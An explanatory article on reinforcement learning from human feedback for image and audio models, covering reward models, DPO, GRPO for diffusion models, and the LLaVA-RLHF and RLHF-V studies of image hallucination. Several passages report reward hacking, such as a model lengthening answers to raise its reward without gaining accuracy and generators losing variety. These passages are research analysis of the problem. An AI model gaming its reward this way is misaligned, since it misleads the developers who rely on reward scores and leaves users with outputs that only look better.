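# Human feedback for AI models that handle images and audio, and what it does for image detail

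## How human feedback trains models that handle images and sound

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or rate the outputs, and training shifts the model towards the kind they judged better. The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge, such as making a good picture of a harbour at dusk. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on language models, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers now also apply it to models that answer questions about pictures, draw, make music, or listen and speak.

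### Two kinds of model, two senses of detail

Some of these models take in an image or a recording and respond in text. A vision-language model, for instance, can answer a question about a photograph. Others, such as text-to-image models and music generators, produce images or sound from a written prompt. A few systems do both. The distinction matters for feedback because raters check a vision-language model's text against a picture, whereas with a text-to-image model they judge the picture itself.

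It also distinguishes two meanings of "image detail". *Descriptive detail* is how many specifics a model gives about an image, and how many are right. Suppose a vision-language model says a photograph of a kitchen shows a blue kettle on the left-hand burner beside two lemons. If the photograph contains one lemon and no kettle, the answer is detailed but mostly wrong. The claim about the kettle is a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support.

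*Generated detail* is the fine structure of a picture that a model has drawn. If a text-to-image model draws a pianist in a shop window, the generated detail includes the number of fingers on each hand, the weave of the jacket and the lettering on the glass. A sixth finger is an artifact, a visible flaw that the generator produced. Evidence that feedback improves the detail in a model's sentences is very weak evidence that it improves generated detail.

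### From example answers to preference pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work adapts. The researchers used it to train InstructGPT, a text-only forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation. Forty contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. For a vision-language model, the examples pair an image and a question with a good answer. For a text-to-image model, they pair prompts with well-made pictures. Imitation teaches the model the right form of output, but it doesn't show which of two acceptable outputs people prefer, and it includes no examples of what to avoid.

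In the next step, the fine-tuned model produces two or more outputs for the same input, and a person marks which is better. Two outputs and that label make up a preference pair. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), each ranking covered four to nine outputs, so a single prompt could yield 6 to 36 pairs.

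Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the usual reason for asking raters to compare answers rather than write better ones or give marks, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. That must be even more true for pictures and music, since few raters can paint or compose. Some projects collect scores from 1 to 5, or ask how much better the winner is, but developers commonly reduce all of this to "A beat B" before training. Companies can also gather comparisons from ordinary use. Midjourney and most other popular image generators show several images for each prompt, and the user's choice becomes training data.

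A preference pair records only which of two outputs is better, as Lambert points out, and both may be wrong. If two descriptions of a kitchen image both mention a kettle that isn't there, the rater still has to choose one. The choice also reflects the rater's taste, and raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

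### The reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula

People can't judge the millions of outputs produced during training, so developers train a reward model to score them instead. It takes an input and an output and returns a single number. For text, the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into that number.

The preference pairs contain no scores, only winners and losers. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two:

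$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as a prompt or a photograph with a question, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two outputs for it. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The score of an output is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two images score 3 and 2, the gap is 1, and the formula gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance of being preferred, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

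A reward model's predicted preference between two outputs depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A reward model trained only on pairs that share a prompt therefore learns to rank images of a harbour against each other, but this training doesn't make its harbour scores comparable with its scores for portraits.

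Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices people made. For a pair with preferred output $y_w$ and rejected output $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights. When the model puts the preferred output ahead by 1, the loss is about 0.31. When it puts the preferred output behind by 1, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly larger.

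### Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drift

The fine-tuned model now generates fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The full objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to output $y$ for input $x$. $D$ is the set of inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs from $D$ and outputs from the model. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's,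 and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving.

In practice, the penalty is often subtracted from each output's score as $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the output has become since the start of training. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output that is now ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on, so a model whose outputs become very different gets unreliable scores. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the model may collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

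For this step, InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small. PPO divides an output's probability under the new weights by its probability under the weights that generated it, and gives no credit for raising that ratio past a set limit, such as 1.2. It usually needs another network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, which the algorithm compares with the reward the output received.

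Because pixels vary continuously, an image generator can be trained by passing gradients from the reward model back through the picture and into the generator. Text generators don't allow this, because they choose separate words and no gradient passes through that choice. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a survey by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes several methods of this kind. One of them, AlignProp, raised an automatic aesthetic score for pictures of animals from 5.64 to 8.71. This is a large rise, but AlignProp was built to raise that score, so it is weaker evidence than a rise in people's opinion of the pictures would be.

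### DPO: learning from the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so it multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1, and for real models it is very expensive to calculate. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, and in that difference the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two models and the pairs. Write $\rho(y)$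 for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much likelier an output has become since training began. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. At the start of training both ratios equal 1, so the bracket inside $\sigma$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

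DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute, since it needs no critic and generates nothing while it trains. However, it learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may no longer resemble what the model produces after some training. The loss also constrains only the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall while both outputs become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. The probabilities are easy to compute word by word for a text answer. Diffusion-DPO adapts the loss for image generators, where the probability of a whole picture is not readily available.

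### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Training mixes random noise into real images, in amounts ranging from a little to so much that only noise is left. A neural network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and learns to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of some tens of steps. To save computing, many models do this on a compressed version of the image and decode the result into pixels at the end. Flow-matching models, now the more common design, mix image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $x_0$ is the image, $x_1$ the noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns the direction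 from image to noise, and the model follows it in reverse to generate a picture. The same methods also generate sound, though many music models instead produce a sequence of audio tokens, much as a language model produces words.

Generated detail arrives late in this process. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain why with a formula for the strength of the image relative to the noise:

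$$S(k,t) = \frac{(1-t)^2}{t^2\,|k|^{\alpha}}$$

Here $k$ is spatial frequency, which is low for broad shapes and high for edges and texture. The exponent $\alpha$ is positive because natural images have most of their energy in broad shapes, whereas noise is equally strong at all frequencies. If $\alpha = 2$, for example, a broad shape with $k = 1$ is as strong as the noise at $t = 0.5$, halfway through the process. A texture ten times finer reaches the noise's strength only at about $t = 0.09$, when more than nine-tenths of the process is over. Early steps therefore determine the layout, and the last few determine details such as fingers, fabric and lettering.

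### Scoring each sample against its siblings

To apply reinforcement learning to such a model, researchers treat every denoising step as an action and score the finished picture. The algorithm they most often use now came from language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops PPO's critic and takes its baseline from a group of samples. The model makes several outputs for one prompt, and each receives an *advantage*:

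$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of outputs in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps that produced the last two images more likely and the steps that produced the first two less likely, within PPO's limits on the size of an update. Comparing outputs for the same prompt also suits a Bradley–Terry reward model, because its scores are only meaningful within a prompt.

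In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the algorithm to flow-matching models. These models normally follow a fixed path from a given noise pattern, which leaves nothing to explore, so the researchers added randomness to each step in a way designed to preserve the overall distribution of images. They trained three copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available generator, each on a different reward. The first copy's accuracy on prompts that specify objects, counts, colours and positions rose from 63% to 95%. The second copy's score for lettering rose from 59% to 92%. This score reflects how many characters must change to correct the text, so a ten-letter sign with one wrong letter earns 90%. A program can check both of these rewards. The third copy trained on PickScore, a reward model built from people's choices between images, and its average score rose from 21.72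 to 23.31.

By late 2026, group-relative training was part of full production pipelines. Ma and colleagues report that one of them, Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, raised its base model's rating in a text-to-image arena from 1115 to 1193. Arena ratings come from head-to-head choices. On the usual Elo scale, a rescaled form of Bradley–Terry, a 78-point lead means that the newer model would beat the base model about 61% of the time.

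### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward score by exploiting its flaws while the output gets no better or gets worse. It is a risk with every method above, because each trains the model to raise a score that only approximates what people want. For images, Liu and colleagues look for two symptoms, lower quality and less variety. When they trained on PickScore without the KL penalty, their quality measures held up, but the pictures for a given prompt became nearly alike. With a well-chosen penalty, training took longer but reached a similar reward and kept the variety. They conclude that very little hacking occurred. However, their evidence for quality comes from four automatic scorers, so it would not reveal a flaw that all four miss.

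Training can also worsen a quality that the reward weighs too lightly. Ma and colleagues collect results from the video generator HunyuanVideo, where group-relative training raised visual quality from 4.51 to 7.03 and motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85 but lowered fit to the prompt from 1.75 to 1.59. Similarly, Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* that in listening tests of the music system MR-FlowDPO, gains in overall preference did not reliably improve how well the music matched its description. They recommend confirming any gain in a training reward with separate judgements or task-specific tests.

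### What changes when the output is not text

A reward model for text works on the same words that the language model wrote, but one for images or sound has to perceive the image or recording. To score the description of the kitchen, it must detect whether there is a kettle, and if its vision is as weak as that of the model in training, it will miss the invented kettle. To score the picture of the pianist, it must detect the sixth finger. Han and colleagues separate three points where errors can arise: compression may discard a detail before generation begins, the generator may fail to produce what the prompt specified, and the evaluator may miss the error. The last is especially problematic for training, because a reward model that cannot tell a five-fingered hand from a six-fingered one gives the two pictures the same score, so training gets no signal about fingers, however many raters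 noticed the extra one.

The images that the reward model scores during training may also differ from those users get. To save time, Liu and colleagues generate training images in 10 steps instead of the 40 they use afterwards, and report no loss of final quality. Savani and colleagues observe that the added randomness makes the training images noisy, and that the scores become less reliable because reward models were trained on clean images. This noise would presumably affect judgements of texture before judgements of layout.

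A preference label gives one bit of information about outputs that contain a great deal of detail. A picture 1,024 pixels square has over a million pixels, and thirty seconds of CD-quality music has 1.3 million samples per channel. Suppose a rater prefers one portrait to another for its light, although its left hand is malformed. The label doesn't record why the portrait won, so training raises the probability of both the light and the malformed hand. Similarly, a description with nine correct details and one invented object may beat a short, accurate one, and training then reinforces the invention too. With enough pairs, these accidents should average out, provided raters penalise the flaw often enough when other things are equal.

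Standard group-relative training of diffusion models gives every denoising step the same advantage, so a step that put an object in the wrong colour earns full credit if later steps repaired it. Savani and colleagues estimate the finished picture from each intermediate stage, score that estimate, and credit each step with the change in score, which made training faster. In their measurements across 256 prompts, with PickScore as the reward, the early steps changed the score most and the late steps changed it little. This may be because people care mostly about composition, or because PickScore is not very sensitive to the detail that late steps add. In the second case, training on it would do little for hands and lettering.

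Sound raises the same difficulty over time, since a fault may last half a second in a clip that is otherwise fine. Ma and colleagues describe Resonate, a text-to-audio model that takes its reward from a large audio-language model. This gives finer feedback on timing and on how sounds combine than an overall measure of similarity between clip and caption. OmniNFT, which generates video and sound together, sends separate rewards to its audio and video parts, so that good video does not raise the reward for bad audio.

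## LLaVA-RLHF: choosing the more accurate answer about an image

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, applied the InstructGPT recipe to a vision-language model and soon found that their reward model missed the errors it was meant to penalize. They named the resulting model, now long obsolete, LLaVA-RLHF and described it as the first of its kind to go through RLHF. Interconnects' *Multimodal LM roundup* supports the slightly narrower claim that this was apparently the first substantial open attempt, and also lists a 2022 DeepMind paper on RLHF for multimodal agents.

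LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA, which joins an image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. LLaVA had learned to talk about images from about 150,000 conversations that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object locations alone. Some of those conversations contained false claims, and LLaVA learned to imitate them. Sun and colleagues suspected that example answers also teach a model to guess, because whoever writes them doesn't know what the model can make out in the image. If an example gives the title of a book whose cover the model can't read, the model learns to guess titles.

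The LLaVA-RLHF researchers first improved the imitation stage by adding about 122,000 examples from human-annotated datasets. The resulting model, LLaVA-SFT+, has versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. These are the right baseline for judging RLHF, because the added examples alone had already made them considerably better than LLaVA.

### Honesty first, then helpfulness

To collect comparisons, the researchers set aside 10,000 LLaVA conversations and had the fine-tuned model produce new versions of the last answer in each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the image and conversation and compared two answers. The 10,000 judgements cost about $3,000. Later collections such as *MM-RLHF* are larger.

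The instructions defined a hallucination as an inaccurate claim that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports. Workers had to choose the answer with less hallucination and consider helpfulness only when neither answer had any. The first question on the form was "Which response has fewer hallucinations in terms of the given image?" Workers who chose a tie then had to decide "which response would be more helpful or less incorrect?"

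The rule could be hard to apply. In one practice example, about a busy street, one answer invented an Apple store and parked vehicles, and the other described a man holding an umbrella when nobody was. The printed solution favours the second answer. In another example, about a sleeping cat, the solution contradicts itself. The label favours the first answer, but according to the explanation, the first answer misplaces the cat's paws and the second is accurate. If workers saw the example in that form, it probably confused them.

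Sun and colleagues trained a single reward model on all the labels, which didn't show whether an answer had won on accuracy or on helpfulness. The workers followed the honesty-first rule, but the reward model could learn it only from the answers they chose. The researchers considered a separate reward model for honesty but left it for future work.

### Captions for the reward model

The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned vision-language model, so it had the same weak vision. In early experiments it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the answers it scored. Collecting more comparisons would have been expensive, and Sun and colleagues saw no guarantee that it would help. That seems right, since preference labels don't record why an answer was preferred. A reward model that can't detect false details may learn to reward other features that preferred answers share, such as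 tone or length. Sun and colleagues report that the model being trained did raise its reward by writing longer answers rather than more accurate ones.

They fixed this by giving the reward model facts about the image as text. Many of the training images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that each have five captions written by people. The researchers added these captions to the reward model's input, both when they trained it on the 10,000 pairs and when it scored new answers. They called the method factually augmented RLHF. The model whose answers were scored did not receive the captions and still had to answer from the image.

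In the earlier example, a kitchen photograph shows one lemon and no kettle. Answer A is "A blue kettle stands on the left-hand burner beside two lemons", and answer B is "A lemon lies next to the stove". Suppose a reward model with poor vision scores A at 1.5 and B at 1.0 because A is more detailed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A then has a 62% chance of winning. If the model is also given the caption "A single lemon beside an empty stove", "empty" rules out the kettle and "single" rules out the second lemon. A language model can find both conflicts by comparing the sentences, without using the picture. If A's score then falls to −0.5, B's chance of winning becomes 82%.

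This works only if a caption happens to cover the false detail. Had all five captions said "a tidy kitchen", the kettle error would probably have gone unnoticed. A true detail that no caption mentions, such as a small magnet on the fridge, may also be mistaken for an invention. Short captions are therefore useful for checking the main objects in a picture but work poorly for fine descriptive detail.

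The researchers added some rewards that needed no perception at all. About 22,000 of the 72,000 training questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions with known answers. A correct choice earned 2 points and a wrong one earned nothing. An unfinished answer lost 8 points. They also adjusted the reward for length:

$$\text{length adjustment} = c \times \frac{\text{tokens in the answer}}{896}$$

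A token is a word or part of a word, and the maximum length was 896 tokens. The coefficient $c$ was −10 for general questions and −40 for requests for a detailed description. For complex reasoning questions it was +2.5, which turned the penalty into a small bonus. A 200-token answer would lose 2.2 points on a general question and 8.9 on a description request, but gain about 0.6 on a reasoning question.

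### Higher scores, same hallucination rate

Sun and colleagues then ran PPO, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model for both sizes of LLaVA-RLHF. GPT-4 graded the resulting models on two benchmarks. One of them, LLaVA-Bench, has 90 questions of three types: conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning. For each question, GPT-4 rated the model's answer and an answer by text-only GPT-4 from 1 to 10. The benchmark score is the model's total as a percentage of GPT-4's, so it can exceed 100.

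| GPT-4's grades | 7B before RLHF | 7B after | 13B before RLHF | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench: conversation | 88.8 | 93.0 | 85.8 | 93.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench: detail | 74.6 | 79.0 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| LLaVA-Bench: complex reasoning | 95.0 | 109.5 | 93.9 | 110.1 |
| LLaVA-Bench: overall | 86.3 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |
| MMHal-Bench: score, 0 to 6 | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
| MMHal-Bench: answers with hallucination | 67% | 68% | 55% | 57% |

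The detail score rose by 4.4 points for the smaller model and 7.0 for the larger. However, the score measures GPT-4's opinion of the descriptions, not how many details were right, and it is based on only about 30 questions. More than half of the overall gain came from complex reasoning, the only question type where longer answers earned a bonus.

A comparison of 7B versions shows that the captions contributed little to the LLaVA-Bench gain. RLHF with a 7B reward model and no captions scored 87.8 overall. Using a 13B reward model raised this to 93.4, and factual augmentation added only 0.7 points more. Augmentation mattered more on MMHal-Bench, where both versions without it scored 1.8, the same as the baseline, and the version with it scored 2.1. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties.

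The researchers built MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination. It has 96 questions about images, in eight types that include counting, spatial relations, full descriptions and objects that aren't in the picture. They picked questions on which the original 13B LLaVA hallucinated. GPT-4, which at the time accepted only text through its public interface, compared each answer with a list of objects in the image and a reference answer by a person. Its scale ran as follows:

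- 3 to 6 for an answer without hallucination, depending on how informative it was
- 0 to 2 for an answer with hallucination, again depending on how informative it was

An answer's score can therefore rise from 0 to 2, or from 3 to 6, without any change in whether the answer contains a false claim. This appears to have happened here, since the average score rose for both models while the share of answers with a hallucination rose by one or two percentage points. On 96 questions, that is one or two answers, which is effectively no change. The 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench given in the paper's abstract is "over other baselines". Compared with the same models before RLHF, the scores improved by 16% and 4%.

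GPT-4's grades may not be reliable either. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people on 94% of hallucination judgements for two models, but Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, considered the benchmark's annotations too incomplete for judging hallucinations. When they re-measured detail, LLaVA-RLHF scored 74.3, the same as the original LLaVA. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, retested the released models on AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with annotated objects. The 7B LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated in 46.6% of its answers, against 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5, although it mentioned slightly more of the objects that were there (53.2% against 51.6%). LLaVA-1.5 is a separate, improved successor to LLaVA, so this is not a before-and-after test of RLHF. On another benchmark, the 13B LLaVA-RLHF did better than LLaVA-1.5, with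 an invented object in 44.7% of its descriptions compared with 51.0%.

### Longer answers and invented details

Some of the gain on LLaVA-Bench may reflect longer answers. Language models that act as judges tend to favour length, as *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) notes from earlier research, and Sun and colleagues acknowledged this preference. In one of their showcase examples, they present the longer of two answers as more helpful. Asked where a photograph was taken, the model before RLHF answered in eight words that it was the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF took 59 words, placed the scene in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, and added that a large sign gave the airport's name. The reference answer mentions only a slogan, "Welcome to Houston, Texas", which would not identify the airport because Houston has more than one.

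The detail score rose despite a heavy penalty on long descriptions, which counts against answer length as the explanation for that score. However, Sun and colleagues did not report answer lengths or compare answers of equal length, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from length, and the complex reasoning scores are the most doubtful.

The length of an answer matters for accuracy as well as for grading. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), researchers raised the limit on answer length from 128 to 1,024 tokens, and the hallucination rate rose from 33.1% to 37.0%. The hallucinations tended to come towards the end of the answer. More recent models show the same pattern. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested vision-language models on chest X-rays and used the length of an answer to predict whether it contained a hallucination. On a scale where 0.5 is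 chance and 1 is perfect, length scored 0.78 across all the models and 0.90 for Gemini 3 Flash. Length was no use as a predictor for narrow questions with short answers.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that a model first describes what it recognises in an image, then runs out of material and adds things that would plausibly be there. On this view, length itself does not cause the hallucinations. When they gave three older models two true sentences about an image and asked for other details, hallucinations appeared earlier in the answer. Cropping the image to about a third of its area had the same effect. If they are right, a long description of a crowded market could be less prone to hallucination than a medium-length one of a bare room.

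The link between description length and hallucination also varies with training. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a model trained on preferences derived from its own checks hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum length than its base model did at 40%. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations.

If longer answers lead to more hallucinations, a model can also lower its hallucination rate by saying less. MMHal-Bench gives an uninformative answer with no hallucinations a 3, but a very informative answer with just one gets at most a 2. Sun and colleagues warned that short or evasive answers could score well on it. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports that a method that reduced hallucination also cut average caption length from 61 words to 30 and the share of real objects mentioned from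 78% to 70%.

Captions can lose detail without getting shorter. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, examined four later versions of LLaVA-1.5 that had gone through preference training. One of them wrote slightly longer captions than the base model, 93 words against 90, but named only 2.2 kinds of object per caption instead of 3.2. Lee then made the base model stop earlier, until it named the same share of the real objects as each trained version. For three of the four, this reproduced 58% to 86% of the reduction in hallucinated mentions. When Lee matched the number of words instead, early stopping reproduced at most 22% of the reduction for those three. Most of their apparent gain in accuracy therefore came with a loss of descriptive detail. The base model's caption for the same picture named about half of the real objects they had missed.

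## RLHF-V: correcting the wrong words in image descriptions

The workers who judged answers for LLaVA-RLHF could only choose the better one. In the same year, Yu and colleagues developed RLHF-V, in which each annotator looked at an image and one description of it and replaced the passages that were wrong. The original and edited descriptions formed a preference pair, with the edited one preferred. The researchers trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives extra weight to the words the annotator changed.

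### Why edit rather than rank

Long descriptions are difficult to rank because each tends to be right about some things and wrong about others. One description of the kitchen photograph might count the lemons correctly but invent a kettle, while another mentions no kettle but miscounts the lemons as two. Annotators could reasonably choose either. As with any preference pair, the label wouldn't show which words led to the choice, and both descriptions might be wrong about something else, such as the time on the wall clock.

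Yu and colleagues also argue that rankings are an inefficient way to learn. They divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected output into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is what people preferred, such as accuracy. $Y_s$ is any shallow feature that happens to be common in preferred outputs, such as a favourite phrase, and learning it leads to reward hacking. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. Nobody can measure the three terms, but the equation makes the case for editing clear. Two separately written descriptions differ in almost every sentence, so most of the difference is noise, whereas an edited description differs from the original only where the annotator found an error.

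Others had already begun using feedback on parts of an answer. For text-only models, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used several reward models, each scoring every short segment for one kind of behaviour. Gunjal and colleagues had annotators mark the inaccurate parts of image descriptions and trained a model to avoid them. Yu and colleagues point out that these marks don't show the model what to write instead.

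Editing probably doesn't remove $Y_s$ completely. Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the RLHF-V pairs in *Painting with Words*. It picked the preferred output in 94.7% of unseen pairs from the same dataset, but in only 48.7% and 30.7% of pairs from two datasets built with AI models, RLAIF-V and POVID, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models trained on other datasets also transferred badly, and some of the labels the models failed to predict may be wrong. Still, a reward model that had learned only to prefer accurate descriptions should have done better than chance.

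The annotators fixed false statements but did not have to add things the model had left out. The pairs therefore reward accuracy and do not directly reward completeness.

### The edited descriptions

The dataset has about 1,400 responses. The prompts came partly from an existing collection of instructions and partly from GPT-4, which wrote requests for detailed descriptions. Muffin, an open vision-language model with a 13-billion-parameter language model inside, wrote the responses. After editing, they averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, which makes about 3,700 corrections in all. The errors were of these types:

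| Type of error | Share of corrections |
|---|---|
| Objects | 41.2% |
| Positions | 20.3% |
| Numbers | 16.5% |
| Attributes, such as colour | 10.0% |
| Actions | 5.3% |
| Other | 6.8% |

Many hallucination benchmarks check only whether the objects named in a description are in the image, so they would miss most of what these annotators corrected.

### Dense DPO

Ordinary DPO scores a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and every token counts equally. Yu and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average, and called the result dense direct preference optimization:

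$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the image and prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the response, and $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. The unchanged tokens are $y_u$ and the corrected tokens are $y_c$. The weight $\gamma$ on corrected tokens was 5. Dividing by the total weight, $N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$, stops longer responses from scoring higher. The new score replaces the log-probability throughout the DPO loss, for both the model in training and the frozen reference model.

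If an annotator corrected 4 tokens in a 64-token response, those 4 tokens carry 4/64 of the weight in ordinary DPO, or about 6%. Dense DPO counts each corrected token five times, so the 4 tokens count as 20, the other 60 count as 60, and $N$ is 80. The corrected tokens then carry 20/80 of the weight, or 25%.

The extra weight matters less than these shares suggest. The two versions of a description are identical up to the first correction, so the model gives that opening the same probability in both. Ordinary DPO subtracts one version's score from the other's, so the opening cancels. The unchanged words after the correction don't cancel exactly, because they follow different text, but much of the difference should already come from the corrected words. Ordinary DPO should therefore do nearly as well on the same pairs.

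### What changed after training

Yu and colleagues used three tests of hallucination. Object HalBench compares the objects in a model's descriptions of 300 COCO photographs with a full list of labels. For MHumanEval, people marked every hallucination in 146 responses, 50 of them from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench. For the third test, MMHal-Bench, people judged the answers, and GPT-4 graded only how informative they were. GPT-4V, in the last column, was OpenAI's first version of GPT-4 that accepted images.

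| | Muffin | RLHF-V | LLaVA-RLHF | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination, % (lower is better)** | | | | |
| Object HalBench: responses | 50.5 | 12.2 | 38.1 | 13.6 |
| Object HalBench: object mentions | 24.5 | 7.5 | 18.9 | 7.3 |
| MHumanEval: objects | 33.6 | 21.9 | 37.7 | 22.6 |
| MHumanEval: positions | 16.4 | 7.5 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| MHumanEval: numbers | 26.0 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| MHumanEval: any type | 74.7 | 55.5 | 72.6 | 45.9 |
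| MMHal-Bench: responses | 68.8 | 52.1 | 65.6 | 31.3 |
| **GPT-4's grades (higher is better)** | | | | |
| MMHal-Bench: informativeness | 33.4 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 47.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench: conversation | 89.3 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA-Bench: detail | 79.7 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 102.5 |
| LLaVA-Bench: complex reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 | 111.4 | 106.7 |

The paper's abstract gives a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate for objects in the human evaluation, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of responses with a hallucination of any type fell from 74.7% (109 of 146) to 55.5% (81 of 146), a relative reduction of 26%. This was a large improvement for 1,400 examples and under an hour of training on eight GPUs, but people still found something false in more than half of the responses.

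RLHF-V matched GPT-4V on object hallucinations but not on hallucinations overall. GPT-4V's hallucinations were also more concentrated. The worst 46% of its flawed responses contained three-quarters of its hallucinations, while the same share of RLHF-V's hallucinations was spread across the worst 65% of its flawed responses.

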